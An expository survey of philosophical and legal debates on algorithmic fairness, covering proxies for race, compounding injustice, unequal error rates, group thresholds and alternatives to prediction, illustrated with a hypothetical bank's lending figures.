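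Matching presupposes that the relevant features are separate from race. If living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of what it is to be Black in a certain city, then a Black and a white defendant from similar neighbourhoods are not alike in everything but race. The matched comparison still shows whether the court treated people with the same risk alike, but not what would have happened to either defendant as a member of the other group.

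### When is a feature a proxy for race or sex?

Many models are not given race or sex directly but use features correlated with them. A law or policy that forbids the use of race may therefore also have to forbid proxies for race, but people disagree about what makes a feature a proxy. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) reviews the main accounts and finds a counterexample to each.

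On the simplest account, a feature is a substitute for a protected trait if the two are strongly correlated, which is called *statistical fit*. Suppose an employer has 500 female and 500 male applicants, and 20 of the women attended a women's college. Of the applicants who attended one, 100 percent are women, but only 4 percent of the women attended one. Whether attendance is a good statistical substitute for sex depends on which figure we use. Anyone who adopts this account also has to decide how strong the correlation must be.

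The law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz instead define a proxy by its *information value*: a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with the protected trait. In their example, a life insurer is barred from using genetic information, but its model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Suppose that 30 percent of people with the mutation that causes the disease make a claim and 10 percent of others do, whether or not they belong to the group. If four in five members have the mutation, 26 percent of members will make a claim. If the insurer already knew who had the mutation, membership would not improve its predictions, so membership is a proxy.

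But on this account, a ZIP code is not a proxy for race in lending, because ZIP codes also reflect wealth and income and so would help predict repayment even among people of the same race. The word "only" in the test keeps many features from counting as proxies, since they have at least a little predictive value of their own.

On a third account, which Hellman proposed and then criticised in earlier work, a feature is a proxy for a trait if the two are correlated because of past discrimination or injustice. ZIP codes count as proxies for race, because housing discrimination helped segregate American cities. The Facebook group does not count as a proxy, since people with a genetic disease would probably seek each other's support even in a society that had never mistreated them.

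The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson defends a similar account in *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025), which separates the practical problem of keeping proxies out of a model from the "hard" problem of saying what a proxy is. For Johnson, a feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does through a chain of causes that began with discrimination against the protected group. The paper's subtitle, "Proxies Aren't Intentional; They're Intentional", uses "intentional" in two senses. A feature can be a proxy without anyone intending to discriminate, but a proxy is "intentional" in the philosophical sense of being *about* something, in this case the protected group.

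Johnson does not require a proxy to correlate with group membership today. Suppose a city once forced a minority to live in one district, and a bank still marks down applicants from there. Suppose also that so many other people have moved in that residents are now no more likely than anyone else to belong to the minority. The district could still be a proxy. An auditor with only current records of residence and race would miss it, however complete the records, because the evidence is in the city's history.

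Johnson treats the feeling that a case is morally dubious as a fallible sign that the feature is meaningfully connected to the protected group. Hellman also objects that these feelings may instead reflect whether we *should* treat the feature like the protected trait, which is a moral question. If so, Johnson's theory is less purely descriptive than it is meant to be.

American constitutional law relies on a fourth account, based on the decision-maker's intentions. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifelong preference for state jobs, when about 98 percent of veterans were men. The Court declined to treat this as sex discrimination because it found no evidence that legislators had chosen the preference in order to exclude women. By this standard, a machine learning model rarely uses a proxy unless someone designed it to.

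The accounts give different answers about the same features, assuming that nobody chose them in order to discriminate:

| Account | Facebook group as a proxy for a genetic trait | ZIP code as a proxy for race |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical fit | Yes, if the correlation is strong enough | Yes, if the correlation is strong enough |
| Information value | Yes | No |
| Past injustice | No | Yes |
| Intention | No | No |

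Hellman thinks that each account describes one way people use the word "proxy", and that no fact about proxies shows which account is correct. We care about proxies because we want to know when to treat a feature as if it were race or sex. Hellman argues that this depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects certain traits. Suppose an employer consciously ignores race but, because of an unconscious bias, underrates a Black applicant's qualifications. If discrimination depends on the employer's own reasons, this is not racial discrimination, and only deliberately chosen features can be proxies. If discrimination depends instead on what caused the decision, the employer has racially discriminated, and a model can use proxies without anyone intending it to.

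Hellman favours the causal view and holds that the law protects race and sex because treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them. On this account, a feature is a proxy if using it has a similar social meaning. This would make some disputes about the nature of social groups less urgent. If an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, we need not decide whether using a wheelchair is a proxy for disability or part of what disability is, because the employer's conduct should face the same scrutiny either way. Hellman concedes that this will not settle every case, since some features may be part of race on a constructivist view but lack the social meaning that would make them proxies.

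American colleges can no longer legally give applicants a preference for their race, so some may instead favour applicants whose parents did not attend college, hoping to admit more Black and Latino students. In July 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told recipients of federal funds that such neutral criteria are unlawful if they function as proxies and the institution intends them to advantage or disadvantage people by race. Hellman would not consider the college's intention enough to make the preference a proxy, and would also ask whether being the first in a family to attend college has a social meaning like that of race.

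## Is it fair to act on accurate data about an unjust world?

Even if a model uses accurate measurements and no proxies for race, its data may still record the effects of past injustice. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) distinguishes two ways in which injustice affects data. If sexist managers give women worse reviews than men who work equally well, the reviews are wrong, and correcting them makes a hiring model more accurate and fairer. But if a city underfunds the schools in poor neighbourhoods, some children will leave school with weaker skills, and accurate test results will show this. In the published version of the paper, Hellman (2023) notes that more accurate data will not reduce this kind of unfairness.

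The bank that lends only to people with savings is a good test case because its records contain no errors. In group A, 700 of every 1,000 people have savings, and in group B, 400 do. Savers repay 80 percent of the time and others 50 percent, and the bank requires a 70 percent chance of repayment. Suppose B has fewer savers because employers discriminated against its members for decades. Does the bank do anything wrong when it refuses the members of B who have no savings?

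### Wronging a person and harming a society

Hellman argues that the bank has a moral reason to lend to the victims of that discrimination, though other reasons may outweigh it. She gives the example of Amy, whose partner abuses her. Victims of domestic abuse are more likely than other women to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that sets accurate prices will charge Amy more. The insurer did not abuse her, but it uses the abuse as its reason for the higher price, so the abuse now costs her money as well. Hellman calls this *compounding injustice*, which means taking an injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for doing something that deepens the harm to the victim. Her moral premise is that compounding an injustice counts against an action, over and above the harm itself.

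The bank seems to meet both conditions. It refuses people because they have no savings, some of them have none because of discrimination, and the refusal sets them back further. But if B would have had as many savers as A without discrimination, and all of B's current savers would still have had savings, then discrimination explains the lack of savings for only 300 of B's 600 non-savers. The bank cannot tell which 300. Hellman thinks it should use the best evidence it has, and that its reason to lend is weaker when a refusal is less likely to compound an injustice. That reason may also be too weak to change the decision. Half of the non-savers would default, and Hellman accepts that the principle may help only people who fall just short of a standard, such as an applicant with a 68 percent chance of repaying.

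Choosing other features may not help either. Hellman imagines a lender that stops using salary, because employers have discriminated against Black applicants, and uses credit history, health and marital status instead. Discrimination can damage all three. An institution that acts alone may also put itself at a disadvantage. An insurer that charged Amy the average price could lose customers to competitors, so Hellman suggests that a law may have to bind all insurers. Many American states have passed such laws to protect victims of abuse.

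In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) objects to accurate selection because of its effects on society. Eidelson argues first that inequality does extra harm when it follows lines such as race. If employers expect Black applicants to have fewer skills and hire fewer of them, young Black people have less reason to train, which confirms the expectation. Because Americans' neighbourhoods and social networks are largely segregated, when one person can't find work, the people around them also have fewer opportunities. Stigma makes the public less willing to help, which Eidelson illustrates by comparing responses to crack in Black communities with responses to opioids in white ones. Eidelson then argues that accurate selection reproduces the pattern, because disadvantaged people have had fewer chances to acquire what selectors look for.

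This argument would apply even to a bank that could see the future. If the bank knew exactly who would repay, it would lend to 710 people in A and 620 in B, a gap of 90. Knowing only who has savings, it lends to 700 and 400, so accurate but imperfect prediction widens the gap to 300. Eidelson's explanation is that disadvantaged people who would succeed tend to share more features with people who fail, so they are harder to identify in advance.

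This does not mean that the bank should lend to non-savers. Eidelson considers a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria. Many of the new borrowers default and end up worse off than if they had never borrowed. If that sets back the disadvantaged group overall, the argument favours the stricter criteria, even though they produce a larger gap in lending. This could be true of B, since half of its non-savers are likely to default.

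The two arguments support lending to different people. Suppose a man in A has no savings because an employer cheated him of his wages, and a man in B lost his savings in a bad investment. Hellman's principle gives the bank a reason to lend to the man in A. Hellman leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune. Eidelson's argument supports lending to the man in B, because that would narrow the gap between the groups, however it arose. Under Eidelson's version, the bank does not have to trace each applicant's history, which it could rarely do, but it does have to predict the social effects of its lending, which is also difficult.

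### People who are hard to tell apart from their group

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one, and someone could improve it without making predictions unreasonably worse for the advantaged group. They call this view *situated predictive justice*. The reasons to care about the gap come from a particular society's history, so they need not apply to people assigned to two rooms at random.

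The bank makes the wrong decision about 29 percent of people in A and 38 percent in B, counting both the borrowers who default and the people it refuses who would have repaid. For Lazar and Stone, whether this is unfair depends on whether the bank could do better. If it also used rent records, which separate reliable non-savers from unreliable ones, it would be wrong about only 20 percent of people in each group. Their objection would no longer apply, although the bank would still refuse twice as many people in B as in A. If no such records existed, the bank would also pass their test, because nobody could improve its model. Unlike Hellman and Eidelson, Lazar and Stone describe an unfairness that better data can sometimes remove.

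Grant calls a related problem *evidentiary unfairness*. Disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan or stay out of trouble struggle to show that they differ from others in their group. Of the 620 people in B who would repay, 300 have no savings to show the bank, compared with 150 of the 710 in A. Rent records would let 240 of those 300 show that they are good risks, but the other 60 would still look like people who default.

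Someone in A who would repay but has no savings faces the same obstacle, so the argument needs a further premise. That premise might be that the obstacle is worse when it mostly affects people who already have less, or that it is unfair for a group to bear more than its share of such mistakes. A defender of the bank can accept Grant's description and reject the premise.

### Could the bank be doing nothing wrong?

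A defender could also say that the employers, not the bank, wronged the members of B. The bank holds everyone to one standard, and its estimates are as good as its records allow. If the victims are owed something, the employers or the government should provide it, not whichever lender they happen to apply to. The philosophers Hedden and Eva hold a compatible view of scores, since they think we can judge whether an algorithm is fair in itself without considering the history of real social groups.

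This reply conflicts less with the earlier arguments than it seems. Eidelson claims only that lending in this way harms society, not that the bank is unfair to the people it refuses. Hellman's principle concerns the decision to refuse someone, which can compound an injustice even if the score behind the decision is fair.

*Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* (2025) raises a political objection to the leading accounts of bias. Activists and officials who call an algorithm biased usually demand that someone repair it, compensate people or stop using it. The paper argues that anyone who makes such demands in public policy owes others a public justification. It argues that the leading accounts cannot supply one because they assume that justice requires some form of equality and that any action contributing to an unjust situation is wrong, and reasonable people reject both assumptions.

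The objection is weaker against Hellman, who claims only that compounding an injustice counts against an action. People can think that Amy's partner wronged her without being egalitarians. The objection is a greater problem for Eidelson, who relies partly on the value of equal opportunity. But Eidelson also argues that racial patterns in inequality cause more misery overall, and people who care little about equality may still accept that as a reason.

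Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, criticizes the bank's defence from the opposite direction. In one of Kasy's examples, a company promotes the employees who an algorithm predicts will add most to profits. It passes over Lakisha, whom the algorithm rates as more likely to have children, and Jamal, whom it rates as more likely to have to care for elderly relatives. An economist testifies that the algorithm is unbiased, since it maximizes profits as intended. Kasy argues that most definitions of fairness likewise count only departures from the decision-maker's own goal as bias, so they protect the company's interests and not those of Lakisha and Jamal. This is a fair criticism of predictive parity, but a weaker one of equalized odds, which can require a lender to give up profitable loans. Kasy would judge an algorithm by its effects on people's welfare, with more weight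 on those who are worse off.

### When equal rates make people worse off

Judging decisions by their effects can also count against fairness measures meant to protect minorities. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show how with diabetes screening, where a test is worthwhile if the risk is above about 1.5 percent. They compared using that threshold for everyone with using thresholds that equalize the share of each group that gets tested, or the share of people with diabetes who miss a test:

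| | White patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, with one threshold of 1.5% | 76% | 93% |
| Thresholds that test 85% of each group | about 1% | about 2.5% |
| People with diabetes who miss a test, with one threshold | 1.7% | under 0.1% |
| Thresholds that bring this to 0.7% in each group | 0.9% | 2.5% |

Under either kind of equality, a white patient with a 1.2 percent risk gets a test that is probably not worth doing, while an Asian patient with a 2 percent risk misses a worthwhile one. Equalizing the missed cases also means missing more Asian patients who have diabetes.

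This argument is strong when a correct decision benefits the person it concerns and there are enough tests for everyone. It applies less easily to bail. A court detains people to protect others, so a higher threshold for one group may help its defendants while exposing other people to more crime. When money is limited, as with rides to court, a policy that does more good overall may do less for one group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that someone could defend equal rates as a moral principle regardless of the results. They ask that such a person acknowledge the harm to patients, since people who adopt these measures usually mean to help those same patients.

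### Changing what follows from a score

A court that cannot make its predictions fairer can still change how it uses them. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) suggests responding to a high risk of reoffending with social and material support instead of jail. Some American programmes do this, and Green cites evidence that they improve defendants' well-being and reduce reoffending. Several jurisdictions have also stopped seeking pretrial detention for people arrested for misdemeanors and non-violent felonies, and have observed no increase in reoffending, though other things may have changed at the same time.

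If a flag from COMPAS led to an offer of housing or drug treatment, a needless offer would do little harm, and the more serious mistake would be to overlook someone who needed help. In Broward County, COMPAS failed to flag a larger share of the white defendants who were arrested again than of the Black ones. The error rates would be as unequal as before, but white defendants would now be at a disadvantage because they would be overlooked more often, though missing an offer of help is less harmful than being jailed.

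Support is a limited remedy because it does not protect the public from every dangerous defendant, and an agency with too few programme places still has to choose among the people it flags.

### Different thresholds for different groups

Another option is to keep the scores and apply a different threshold to each group. The philosopher Long argues that fairness requires giving equal weight to the harm errors do in each group, and that thresholds should differ when that harm differs. A court willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime would use a threshold of 25 percent. If detention harmed members of one group one and a half times as much, perhaps because they more often lost their homes and jobs, the threshold for that group would be 37.5 percent.

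Eidelson cites an argument by Kleinberg and other researchers that a decision-maker who cares about the make-up of the group it selects should still use the most accurate predictions available, and change only how it acts on them. If someone distorts the predictions instead, nobody can see how much risk the institution has accepted to get a more equal result.

American law restricts this remedy. Green writes that an explicitly higher risk threshold for Black defendants would often be illegal *disparate treatment*, or treating people differently because of a trait such as race. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues add that courts hold the explicit use of race to a standard that is notoriously hard to meet. In 2023, the Supreme Court also ruled against considering race in college admissions.

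US law is more lenient toward neutral rules with unequal effects, or *disparate impact*, than toward rules that explicitly treat people differently by race or sex. Hellman wrote in 2020 that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection does not forbid disparate impact by race or sex, but that federal statutes do in some areas, including employment and housing, unless the institution can justify its rule. Hellman adds that some other countries have stronger and broader prohibitions. An employer may therefore have to justify a skills test that excludes more Black applicants, but it cannot legally correct the imbalance by setting a lower pass mark for them.

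### Changing the base rates

The fairness measures conflict because base rates are unequal, so another remedy is to change the conditions that make those rates unequal. Green cites research that wider access to education, welfare and affordable housing reduces crime, and proposes repealing criminal laws that legislators passed to subjugate minorities. For the bank, a policy that raised the share of savers in B from 40 to 70 percent would make the two groups' results identical without changing the bank's model.

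Policies that help both groups in the same proportion narrow the gap less. Suppose two groups reoffend at rates of 50 and 30 percent, and a housing programme cuts both by a quarter, to 37.5 and 22.5 percent. If a tool's flags are equally reliable in both groups and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each, then by Chouldechova's equation the first group's false positive rate is 2.3 times the second's before the programme and 2.1 times after it. The court or bank that uses the model usually has no power to introduce such programmes. They can also take years to work, and judges have to decide cases in the meantime.

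### Doing without prediction

An institution could also stop making predictions, but that takes more than giving up the algorithm. Mayson, a legal scholar, argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that rejecting algorithms, removing inputs correlated with race, and equalizing predictions are at best superficial remedies for racial inequality in risk assessment, because the "deep problem is the nature of prediction itself." Any forecast uses the past to guess the future, including a judge's intuitive estimate of risk. Human decisions can also have their own biases, as Amsterdam found when it examined its caseworkers.

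A court that gave up prediction would decide on other grounds, for instance by releasing everyone charged with a minor offense. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, lists objections to predicting crime that would remain even if a tool treated every race alike. By jailing people for what they might do, the state may fail to respect them as responsible for their own choices. The harm may also be out of proportion to the benefit. Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded that detention is justified only for someone who poses an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify such people. If they are right, courts should not use these scores to detain anyone, and the choice between fairness measures for detention hardly matters.

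Some tools may not predict anything useful. Reporters tested Retorio, which assesses job applicants from videos, and found that digitally adding glasses or a bookshelf to a video made its score much higher. Narayanan points out that companies advertise that their hiring tools pass bias audits but have not let independent researchers test whether the tools predict job performance. A tool that rated applicants at random would pass an audit for equal selection rates.

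Where prediction works, giving it up can be expensive. If the bank lent at random, about a third of its loans would fail instead of a fifth. But Narayanan cites research by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, a welfare agency does more good by spending money to help more people than by spending it to identify the neediest more accurately.

### Looking beyond the algorithm

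Green combines several of these remedies under the name *substantive algorithmic fairness*. The usual approach, which Green calls formal, examines one decision in isolation. But if Black defendants reoffended more often because of the conditions in which they lived, a court that followed even a perfectly accurate risk tool would jail more of them, in effect punishing Black communities for those conditions. Green proposes three steps instead:

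1. Ask whether the differences between groups reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse.
2. If so, look for reforms that reduce the differences or the harm to people who receive bad scores.
3. Ask whether an algorithm would help to carry out those reforms.

The answer to the last question may be no. But several states use algorithms to help clear old criminal records, and Green expects this to benefit minorities and poor people most. If the first step reveals no hierarchy, Green accepts the ordinary fairness measures.

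This mostly lowers what is at stake, though Green presents it as an escape from the impossibility theorems. The theorems still apply as long as base rates differ and a court detains some people based on imperfect predictions. Green comes close to conceding this, writing that without social hierarchies the conflict would not arise or would at least be less concerning. Scarce goods raise the same difficulty. A society can create more routes to a comfortable life for people without a degree, as Green recommends, but a college with 1,000 places must still reject some applicants by some rule. People also disagree about which inequalities amount to a hierarchy. Green acknowledges that this question has no neutral answer and wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant say in it.

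Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, doubts that it makes sense to ask whether an algorithm is fair. An algorithm's statistics show little about what happens to people, and examining the algorithm cannot show whether the whole decision-making process is fair. Narayanan therefore calls the question a category error, meaning that it treats fairness as a property of the wrong kind of thing.

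After Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Stevenson found that the scores were no more racially biased than judges' discretion. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties had become more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Within each county, the increase in releases was similar for both races. An audit of the scores alone would have missed this cause. Narayanan wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", which include the staff who act on scores, the people who set the goals, and the procedures for explaining decisions and hearing appeals.

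Narayanan also thinks some questions of fairness belong to democratic politics rather than scholarship. In 2016 reporters found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it chose the neighbourhoods based on efficiency and cost. People can write a fairness formula to support almost any view of how much a delivery company should do to correct the effects of past injustice, so Narayanan would leave that question to public debate.

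But "category error" is too strong. An algorithm can be faulty even if fairness also depends on the institution using it. The health-care tool that predicted cost instead of illness was faulty in this way, and replacing its target variable removed most of the measured disparity. Narayanan accepts that fairness measures can serve as diagnostics and that some algorithms have discriminated in ways their owners could address. Amazon, for example, scrapped a résumé-screening program after finding that it was biased by gender. A more defensible claim is that good statistics for an algorithm do not show that an institution's decisions are fair.

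Leaving the rest to politics is also a problem because, as Narayanan observes, redistribution is unpopular in the United States. That may explain why reforms fail, but it doesn't show that the people in B have no claim to help.
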